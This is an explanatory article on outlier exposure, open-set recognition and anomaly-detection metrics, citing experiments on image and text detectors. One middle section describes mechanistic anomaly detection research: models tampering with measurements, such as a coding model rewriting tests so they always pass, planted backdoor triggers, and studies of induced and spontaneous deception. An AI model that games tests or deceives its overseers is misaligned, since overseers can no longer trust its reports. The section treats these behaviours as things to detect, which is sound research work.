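# Outlier exposure and training on known anomalies when future anomalies are unforeseen

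## What does it mean to detect an anomaly that nobody foresaw?

Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a new case belongs with a body of ordinary cases. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, factories to look for defective parts, and network operators to look for intrusions. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace interest in the problem back to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as "markedly". The choice of measure matters because two images can be close pixel by pixel while differing greatly in what they show.

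Developers often have some examples of anomalies to train a detector on, but the detector may later meet anomalies from sources nobody had thought of. Researchers in novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection have studied, more or less separately, how far training on the known examples helps with the unknown ones. Salehi and colleagues note that borrowing outliers from another dataset is called "outlier exposure" in one line of work and "background modeling" in another, and closely resembles what a third calls semi-supervised anomaly detection. The fields differ largely in what they take as normal, which is usually a single class in novelty detection and several labelled classes, which the model must also tell apart, in open-set recognition.

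### Known types, new types and borrowed outliers

Suppose a shop wants a machine that checks hundred-dollar bills. Scans of genuine bills are the machine's *normal data*, the data that define what to expect (also called "in-distribution data"). The shop also has some forgeries, all made on a colour photocopier. These make up one *anomaly type*, a group of anomalies with a common source or cause.

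A customer may hand over another photocopy, which is a new example of a known type. A forgery from an inkjet printer would be a new type, but it resembles the known one because both can be recognized by their ordinary office paper. A forger may also bleach a genuine five-dollar bill and print a hundred over it. This type is unlike anything in the drawer, and a machine that had learned to check the paper would accept it because the paper is real. Detecting one of these "unseen" bills is little evidence that a machine can detect the others, even though it has met none of them before. For example, it could catch every photocopy and inkjet print but miss every bleached bill.

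An *unforeseen anomaly* is one whose type has no examples in training or in tuning (choosing settings such as the alarm threshold). The inkjet print and the bleached bill both qualify. Researchers cannot test on anomalies they do not have, so they leave a known type out of training and use this *held-out type* in place of an unforeseen one. The definition includes tuning because tuning on a type of anomaly can also give the detector information about it. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) kept their test outliers out of both training and tuning. They declined to compare their results directly with two earlier methods whose developers had fitted settings to each source of test anomalies.

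The shop could also train its machine on play money, gift vouchers and magazine pages. Nobody expects to see these at the till, but they are known not to be genuine bills. They are *auxiliary outliers*, data known not to be normal and not drawn from the anomalies that the detector will encounter. Outlier exposure trains a model with an extra loss that teaches it to treat auxiliary outliers as not normal. Play money is a *near outlier* because it closely resembles real bills, while a magazine page is a *far outlier*.

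Even images used as known outliers can turn out to be normal. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use as outliers for ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In Places, one of these collections, 59.5% of the images they could judge contained an object from one of the 1,000 classes. A detector that correctly accepted such an image was scored as wrong.

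### Three ways to train a detector

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues distinguish three training regimes in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022). In the "unsupervised" regime, the detector trains only on data that developers assume to be mostly normal. In "unsupervised OE" (outlier exposure), a method built for normal data also receives some outliers. In "supervised OE", an ordinary classifier learns to separate normal data from outliers.

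The last two regimes use the same data but differ in the shape of the region they treat as normal. In both, a neural network φ turns an input x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), and a function l(z) between 0 and 1 gives the probability that the input is normal. Training minimises −log l(z) on normal examples and −log(1 − l(z)) on outliers. In a plain classifier, l is a linear function squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. It divides the space of z with a flat boundary, and everything on one side counts as normal, however far away it lies. A *one-class method* instead learns a compact region around the normal data. Liznerski and colleagues built one by setting l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²). The loss on a normal example is then ‖z‖², its squared distance from the origin, so training pulls normal data into a ball around the origin. Anything that lands far from the ball, in any direction, gets a high anomaly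 score.

The usual argument for one-class methods follows from this picture. If the training outliers all lie on one side of the normal data, as the shop's photocopies do, a flat boundary excludes only anomalies on that side. An anomaly elsewhere falls on the normal side of the flat boundary but outside the ball. Liznerski and colleagues show this contrast in a two-dimensional toy example, then report that the argument often fails for deep networks on natural images. With only 256 random outlier images, a plain classifier beat the best earlier methods on their ImageNet test. The one-class version did better when there were fewer than 32 outliers, or when the outliers carried little information about the task. The ball also exists only in the space of z, so if the network maps a bleached bill to the same place as a genuine one, no boundary in that space will separate them.

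These regimes describe the detector but don't specify where its outliers come from. For example, a plain classifier can train on magazine pages or on the forgeries in the drawer. *Supervised anomaly training* uses normal data together with labelled anomalies of the kind the detector is meant to catch. It gives the most direct information about known types, but the detector may learn only those types.

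### Scores and error rates

Most detectors give each case a score, with higher meaning more anomalous, and raise an alarm above some threshold. The most common measure of how well the scores separate anomalies from normal examples is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but anyone who runs a detector has to choose one.

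Two further measures fix the threshold:

- The *false alarm rate at 95% detection* sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and gives the share of normal examples that it then flags.
- The *miss rate at 5% false alarms* sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal examples, and gives the share of anomalies that pass as normal.

The miss rate at 5% false alarms and the false alarm rate at 95% detection are both best at 0, and a detector that guesses at random scores about 95% on either. Between those extremes, the two can differ widely. For example, a detector might rank nine tenths of all anomalies above every normal case but give the remaining tenth, all of one type, the same distribution of scores as normal data. Its AUROC is 0.95. At 5% false alarms, it misses 9.5% of all anomalies, which is nearly all of that tenth. To reach 95% detection, it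 must catch half of that tenth, which means also flagging half of the normal data, so its false alarm rate at 95% detection is 50%.

Papers use the name "FPR95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, for two different measures, depending on which class they treat as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 counts false alarms when 95% of anomalies are detected. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat normal data as positive, so theirs counts outliers accepted when 95% of normal data pass. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn about this ambiguity. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses the same measure as Hendrycks and colleagues but calls it FNR@95. Recent papers still differ. *OOD-RL-Bench*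 (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, counts flagged normal cases, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted outliers. Copying an FPR95 from one paper into another's results table may therefore compare different kinds of error.

The choice of threshold matters especially for unforeseen anomalies, because nobody can adjust it to suit them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They used the same threshold, which flagged 5% of normal images, for every outlier set. The detector missed 4.3% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, another set of object photographs, but 50.9% of those from a set of photographed house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.899.

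### When anomalies are rare

None of these measures depends on how common anomalies are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies and falsely flags 5% of normal cases would do well on most benchmarks. In a million cases with 100 anomalies, it would catch 95 of them and also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 normal cases. About one alarm in 527 would be a real anomaly.

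| Mix of cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies, 500 normal cases | 95 | 25 | 79% |
| 100 anomalies, 999,900 normal cases | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

The upper row has one anomaly for every five normal examples, the proportion that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their tests. With the mix in the lower row, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 before half of the alarms were real. A detector can therefore do well in a benchmark and still overwhelm its operators with false alarms when anomalies are rare, and rare anomalies are usually the ones that nobody foresaw.

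### Anomalies inside a model

In the examples so far, the input itself was odd, such as a strange bill or a strange photograph. With an AI system, the input and output can both look ordinary while the model gets from one to the other in an unusual way. This is called a *mechanistic anomaly*. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on making AI systems safe. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano on joint work with Mark Xu, explains it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to swap it for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and the aim is to detect that difference. ARC stresses that this differs from detecting odd inputs,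 since a model may handle a strange input in the usual way or an innocuous one in an unusual way.

The swapped diamond is close to *measurement tampering*, which is making measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a plainer example. Developers reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model alters the tests so that they always pass.

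A *trusted set* is a collection of examples on which developers know the model behaved normally, and it corresponds to the genuine bills. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. It might learn to label an answer honest or deceptive. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that can output "airplane" because of either an airplane's features or a planted checkerboard pattern. The paper studies backdoors because researchers cannot readily obtain models that reason deceptively on their own.

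### Why real examples are hard to get

The first difficulty with tampering is getting labels. Roger and colleagues assume that overseers can vouch for simple cases, where they understand what the model did. In harder cases, every measurement may look good while nobody can tell whether the outcome was good. Overseers cannot label a sample of these cases by hand because they don't understand them. For simplicity, the researchers constructed the discrepancies between measurements and outcomes in their benchmarks by hand instead of training a model to tamper.

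Deception raises a further difficulty because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding by reflex, with no aim of misleading her, and the same doubt applies to many backdoors. A model asked to play a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President may be writing fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one such prompt with stage directions about its posture. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very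 hard to persuade it otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may not have been lies. Behaviour outside the laboratory has even more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a detector trained on simple lies would work on strategic deception, and argue that nobody can find out without good examples.

Staged deception is much easier to obtain. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases in 28 professional settings, and inducements such as pressure or incentives raised the rate of deception in all nine models tested. Some kinds of deception can still be scarce when a model isn't told to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open model, scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. It often left out inconvenient facts but seldom invented false ones, and Luikham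 dropped a planned category, distortion, because examples were too hard to produce.

Real cases that investigators catch would also make a skewed training set, because the most skilful tampering and the best-hidden lies are the least likely to be caught.

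## How does outlier exposure work, and what did it first show?

Examples of tampering or deception may be scarce, but other kinds of anomalous data are plentiful. For example, someone with photographs of ten kinds of object can download millions of photographs of other things. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether training on such images makes a detector better at catching anomalies from other sources. They introduced the name "outlier exposure" and the general method, but took the loss for classifiers from earlier work.

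### The detector they started from

An image classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as a score. If it is low, no class clearly stands out, and the input may be an anomaly. The score needs no extra computation because every classifier already produces it, but it can miss obvious anomalies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, mention that classifiers of handwritten digits often assign a probability of 91% to some digit when the input is random noise.

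Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why such failures should be expected. A classifier trained only on normal classes learns what separates those classes from one another, which may not help it recognize anything else. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. Outlier exposure adds a requirement to distinguish the normal classes from examples outside them.

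### The objective

In its general form, outlier exposure minimises

average over normal (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · average over outliers x′ of L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ].

Here f is the model, L is its original loss, and y is the correct label of the normal example x. L_OE is the extra loss, and λ sets its weight. L_OE can depend on f(x) as well as f(x′) because some versions compare the outlier x′ with a normal example. If the data have no labels, the formula omits y.

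For a classifier with k classes, L is the usual loss, −log f_y(x), which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The extra loss is the cross-entropy from the classifier's output to the uniform distribution:

L_OE = −(1/k) · [log f₁(x′) + … + log f_k(x′)].

The outlier loss is smallest when each of the k classes gets probability 1/k, so training pushes the classifier to be as unsure as possible about outliers. Lee and colleagues had already used a loss that differs only by a constant, log k, and so has the same gradients. Hendrycks and colleagues set the loss's weight, λ, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

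Suppose that a classifier with ten classes receives a photograph of a teapot, which is an outlier. It gives "ship" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the extra loss is

−(1/10) · (ln 0.91 + 9 · ln 0.01) = 4.15.

The loss is lowest, at ln 10 = 2.30, when every class has probability 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class minus 1/10, which is 0.81 for "ship" and −0.09 for each of the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "ship" falls and the other nine rise. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the probability of "ship" would drop from 0.91 to 0.80 and the loss from 4.15 to 3.47. With λ = 0.5, the gradients are half as large.

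In a real network, the update changes the weights that produced the logits, so it also affects other inputs that share features with the teapot, including actual ships. If a real ship also gets 0.91, its ordinary loss has a gradient of −0.09 on the "ship" logit, which pushes the probability back up. Both losses can be low only if the network computes something that differs between ships and teapots. Hendrycks and colleagues call what the network learns "heuristics" and hypothesized that these would also work on anomalies that were not in the training data. In effect, training compares how common an input is among the normal data and among the outliers, so it does not determine how the network treats inputs that are rare in both.

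Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty about the class is the wrong quantity to measure, and that outlier exposure is among the fixes that don't solve this problem. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog should get a low maximum probability even if it is normal, so a detector based on that probability may flag it. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the alternative of adding an eleventh class for "none of these". Outlier exposure improved these classifiers, but they still did worse than ordinary ones scored by their maximum probability.

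### Why the test anomalies had to be different

Lee and colleagues had already shown that training on outliers from a single source can make a classifier worse at detecting other kinds. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the only outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of house numbers it detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. Detection of other objects, from Tiny ImageNet, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%, and detection of photographed places, from LSUN, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The classifier had learned to recognize house numbers rather than outliers in general, and a test on house numbers alone would have missed the problem.

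The reverse arrangement, with house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, raised detection of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from under 50% to 100%. House numbers are a narrow category, and a network that can tell them from animals and vehicles can probably tell them from most other photographs. CIFAR-10 is much more varied, so a network learns little about what lies outside it from a single kind of outlier.

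Hendrycks and colleagues therefore trained on large, mixed collections of outliers and tested on other datasets. The classifiers for house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 trained on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Two classifiers for larger images, one with Tiny ImageNet as its normal data and the other with Places365, a set of scenes, trained on outliers from about 22,000 ImageNet classes. They tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on eight held-out types of outlier: two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, close-ups of textures, house numbers, two sets of scenes, and CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.

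To choose λ without tuning it to the held-out types, they used anomalies they made themselves, mostly by damaging normal images. For example, they cut an image into 16 squares and shuffled them, averaged two images, or inverted the colours. They also required that λ affect the classifier's accuracy only negligibly. In most experiments they trained the network normally first, then continued for a few more passes through the data with the outliers added. On CIFAR-10, this raised the classification error only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

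The held-out types were not all equally new. One of the homemade anomalies was uniform random noise, which is similar to the noise in the test. "Disjoint" also meant only that the datasets had no images in common, so they could still show the same kinds of things. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that appear in CIFAR from Tiny Images, but a scrape of the web will contain plenty of scenes. Their code page, *outlier exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), later offered a cleaned set of 300,000 images, from which they had removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR and of both scene datasets. *ATOM* (2020), which used Tiny Images in the same way, notes that a small fraction of the outliers may also have been normal. The scenes in the test were therefore probably new examples of a kind of image the detector had already trained on, while emojis or house numbers were much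 less like its training images.

### The results in 2018

These are the averages for images, over all held-out types and ten training runs:

| Normal data | False alarm rate at 95% detection, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
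| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Outlier exposure also improved text classifiers. They were trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, then tested on anomalies that included restaurant reviews, emails and image captions. With 90% of anomalies detected, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier of film reviews.

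The averages for images depend heavily on the artificial types. Without the noise and blobs, the false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 fell from 40.3% to 14.9%, which is still a large improvement. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 70.0% only to 53.3%. Individual types vary even more:

| Normal data | Held-out type | False alarm rate at 95% detection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise with every value −1 or 1 | 47.6% | 0.5% |
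| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scenes from Places365 | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Noise with every value −1 or 1 | 51.7% | 49.0% |
| Places365 | 69 other categories of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Outlier exposure barely improved detection of some of the anomalies closest to the normal data. The Places365 classifier was trained with ImageNet photographs as outliers, and these mostly show objects. A network can separate objects from scenes without learning to tell new scenes from familiar ones, which may be why the 69 unfamiliar scene categories were as hard to detect as before. Outlier exposure also did little to help the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, even though its outliers came from a far more varied collection.

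Inputs that were plainly unlike the normal data weren't always easy to detect either. Outlier exposure hardly improved the Tiny ImageNet classifier's detection of one kind of noise, although the CIFAR-10 classifier almost always detected the same kind. Part of the problem was that the original score used only the largest probability, which left out some of the output's information about the noise. Hendrycks and colleagues got better results by measuring how close the whole output is to uniform. With Tiny ImageNet as the normal data, this raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 0.765 to 0.971 without further training.

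All of these numbers come from small networks and mostly from very small images. In 2018, training with outliers from the start took longer but gave better results, with a false alarm rate of 6.15% on CIFAR-10 instead of 9.5% and a lower classification error. The method didn't transfer easily to larger images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the inventors of outlier exposure couldn't get it to work on ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224 pixels. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn the dataset over ethical problems, so researchers no longer usually repeat the original experiments exactly. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) used the cleaned set of 300,000 images instead, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still includes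 the original method as a baseline.

### House numbers that looked more normal than the training data

Outlier exposure can also work with a *density model*, which, unlike a classifier, doesn't need labelled classes. It learns how probable each input is under the normal data, so an improbable image should be an anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model called PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by its negative log-likelihood per pixel, which is higher for less probable images.

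The model assigned higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC on house numbers was 0.158, far worse than guessing. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same reversal in several kinds of density model. One of their models needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean higher probability. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images. They traced the reversal partly to the lower variance of pixel values in the house numbers, which means a smooth, simple image can be highly probable under a model that has never been trained on anything like it.

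The uniform distribution over classes makes no sense for a density model, so Hendrycks and colleagues used a *margin loss*. For a normal image and an outlier, each with n pixels, the loss is

max{0, n + nll(normal) − nll(outlier)},

where nll is the negative log-likelihood. Dividing by n shows what this does. If the normal image scores 3 per pixel and the outlier scores 2, the loss per pixel is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Once the outlier scores at least 4, one more than the normal image, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

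After two passes of training with Tiny Images as outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on house numbers and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100. The model now usually ranked house numbers as more anomalous than normal images, but it was still not a usable detector, because detecting 95% of them produced false alarms on 86.9% of normal images. Results for language models were also mixed. At 90% detection of foreign text, false alarms fell from 48.5% to about 1% for a model that predicts words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicts characters.

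### Which outliers helped

The easiest way to get outliers is to add noise to normal images. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before. Images from a generator network trained alongside the classifier worked less well than real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 37.3% with generated images, compared with 32.3% for the same kind of network without any outliers. Further training on real outliers reduced the rate to 11.8%.

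Among real outlier images, variety mattered more than quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as normal data and drew outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the results with *AUPR*, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against the share of anomalies caught. Random scoring would give an AUPR of about 17%, because one test case in six was an anomaly.

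| Outlier classes | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Thirty classes gave most of the benefit, and going beyond 50 barely helped. With the roles swapped, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Cutting the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 made a negligible difference, as long as they were still a mixture. Changing the exact source also had little effect. For the classifier of film reviews, outliers from Project Gutenberg's books gave an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.893 with Wikipedia. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) later supported the finding with a theorem that more diverse outliers lower an upper bound on a detector's error, though lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

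How varied the outliers must be depends on the normal data. Liznerski and colleagues found that a single well-chosen outlier image was enough for an AUROC of 0.793 on an ImageNet test where the normal data were one class. They needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, because one outlier can distinguish a single kind of object from much of everything else, but not a large assortment of objects.

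The outliers also have to be reasonably close to the normal data. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with normal points in a small part of a plane. They scattered 100 outliers over a large square, and the classifier still made confident predictions in much of the empty space around the normal points. When they confined the 100 outliers to a smaller square around those points, its predictions were confident only where the normal data lay and uncertain everywhere else, including far outside the smaller square. The outliers were now dense enough around the normal data to fix the boundary on all sides. Real images have thousands of dimensions, so no practical number of outliers could surround them as completely.

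In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that editing the outliers to resemble the normal data improved detection considerably. Without this step, the network could learn *easy cues*, which are superficial differences between the two training sets that are unrelated to what makes a text unusual. For the character-level language model, they converted the Wikipedia text used as outliers to lower case and removed characters that never appear in the normal text. Otherwise, the network could have reached almost zero loss by detecting capital letters, and it would then have failed on any anomaly in lower case.

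Easy cues are especially risky when the real anomalies are subtle. Liznerski and colleagues tested random natural images as outliers for MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured parts whose anomalies are defects, such as damaged screws. The random images were not very informative, because a network can distinguish a screw from a beach without examining the screw's thread.

However, the auxiliary outliers don't need to resemble the test anomalies. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its false alarm rate when detecting 95% of icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. House numbers are a narrow enough category that learning to distinguish them from a wide range of photographs also taught the classifier to exclude icons and emojis.

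Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving extra weight during training to the outliers the network found hardest improved detection of the hardest anomalies, but slightly worsened detection of noise and other inputs without realistic local detail. Hard outliers train the network to make fine distinctions, which can miss the cruder differences between noise and a photograph.

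## How does open-set recognition handle classes it has never seen?

An open-set recognition system has to classify inputs that belong to known classes and reject everything else. For example, a program that identifies fish should tell a cod from a haddock, and answer "unknown" when it gets a species that was not in its training data. An ordinary classifier can't answer "unknown" because its probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, and it always picks the most probable one.

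### Open space risk

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task a formal definition. They imagine a classifier that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog, including a raccoon that lies a long way from any dog in the training data. They argue that there is no good basis for any label so far from known examples, and that a recognizer should pay a price for assigning one. Their *open space risk* is

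R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the recognizer labels x "dog" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, the region far from the training examples, and S is a large ball containing both O and the known dogs. The formula gives the share of the "dog" region that is open space.

Suppose S is a disc of radius 10 and the known dogs fill a disc of radius 1 inside it. A classifier with a flat boundary might label half of S as "dog". That half has an area of 50π, of which 49π is open space, so the risk is 98%. A recognizer that accepts only points within 1.5 of the dogs' centre labels an area of 2.25π, and its risk is 1.25/2.25, or 56%. Shrinking the region to the disc of known dogs would reduce the risk to zero, but the recognizer would reject any new dog that looked slightly unusual. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures errors on the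 training data and λ sets how much those errors count relative to the open-space risk R_O.

The formula penalizes the size of the region that a recognizer assigns to known classes without evidence. It ignores where the unknown classes are, so a raccoon whose features fall among those of dogs adds nothing to the risk. It also doesn't specify how to measure distance or in what space.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measured distance between the lists of scores that a network computes just before softmax. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 of these scores, one per class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also gets high scores for other sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An image of something else may get a high "hammerhead" score without the rest of this pattern.

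Their method, OpenMax, takes a trained network and replaces its softmax step:

1. For each class, average the score lists of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives the class mean.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve converts any new distance into a probability that the image is too far away to belong to the class.
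4. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest scores and reduce each score according to this probability, adjusting the top-ranked classes most. Add up the amounts removed to get a score for an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all 1,001 scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins, or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

For example, a photograph of rocks might score 10 for "baseball" and 4 for the next-highest class. If the image is so far from the baseball mean that OpenMax removes 80% of the baseball score, "baseball" falls to 2 and "unknown" gets at least 8, so the system rejects the image.

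Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but get confident labels from networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Their proof that OpenMax limits open space risk applies only in the space of score lists. If the network gives an unfamiliar fish nearly the same scores as a known shark, OpenMax will probably accept the fish as a known class. They acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject close variants of known classes.

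### Training on known unknowns

OpenMax fits its curves without any outliers, but many object detectors train on them, using a "background" class for everything they should ignore. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides the classes a system should reject into *known unknowns*, which have examples in the training data, and *unknown unknowns*, which appear only after training. A background class works if the known unknowns are representative of the unknown unknowns, which nobody can check in advance. It also requires the network to put all unknowns in one region of its feature space, however little they have in common.

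Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses that avoid this requirement. The *Entropic Open-Set loss* trains the network to give every known class the same probability when the input is a known unknown, just as outlier exposure does. The *Objectosphere loss* adds a penalty based on the length ‖F(x)‖ of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits:

- for a known class, λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²;
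- for a known unknown, λ · ‖F(x)‖².

The penalty is zero for an image from a known class once its feature vector is longer than ξ, while a known unknown is penalized unless its features are all zero. If ξ is 50, the penalty for a feature vector of length 30 is 400λ for a known image and 900λ for a known unknown. In a network without constant terms in its last layer, zero features make every logit zero, so all classes become equally probable.

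Feature vectors are often longer for known classes than for unknown ones, and the Objectosphere loss widens that gap. In an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, feature vectors had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unknown characters. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2.

Dhamija and colleagues then measured the share of known images that a network both accepts and names correctly. These are the results when the threshold lets only 1% of unknown images pass as known:

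| Known classes; known unknowns | Unknown unknowns | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; Latin letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits; Latin letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10; half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
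| CIFAR-10; half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The largest gain was on Devanagari characters, which were new to the network but resemble the Latin letters used in training. Gains on photographs were much smaller, and the Entropic Open-Set loss made the CIFAR-10 network worse on house numbers. Multiplying each probability by the length of the feature vector raised the share of known images that the Objectosphere network accepted and named correctly to 43.3% when the unknowns were the other half of CIFAR-100, and to 54.5% when they were house numbers. The network still rejected or misnamed the rest of the known images.

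The choice of known unknowns also mattered. Training the digit network on letters helped it reject photographs, but training it on photographs did not help it reject letters. The network can use easy cues to tell photographs from digits, but it has to learn the shapes of the digits to tell them from letters.

*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) later applied both losses outside photography, to identify substances from the light they scatter. With a cutoff strict enough to reject every unknown substance, the Objectosphere network gave an inconclusive answer for 0.26% of known samples, compared with 2.37% for the Entropic Open-Set network.

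### What happens with outliers from one source

In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) measured how well a detector works when all of its training outliers come from one dataset. They trained a plain classifier to separate the normal data, the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, from one of four other datasets (CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits or street scenes), then tested it on all four. One version used the pixels, and another used features from a network already trained to tell the 200 classes apart.

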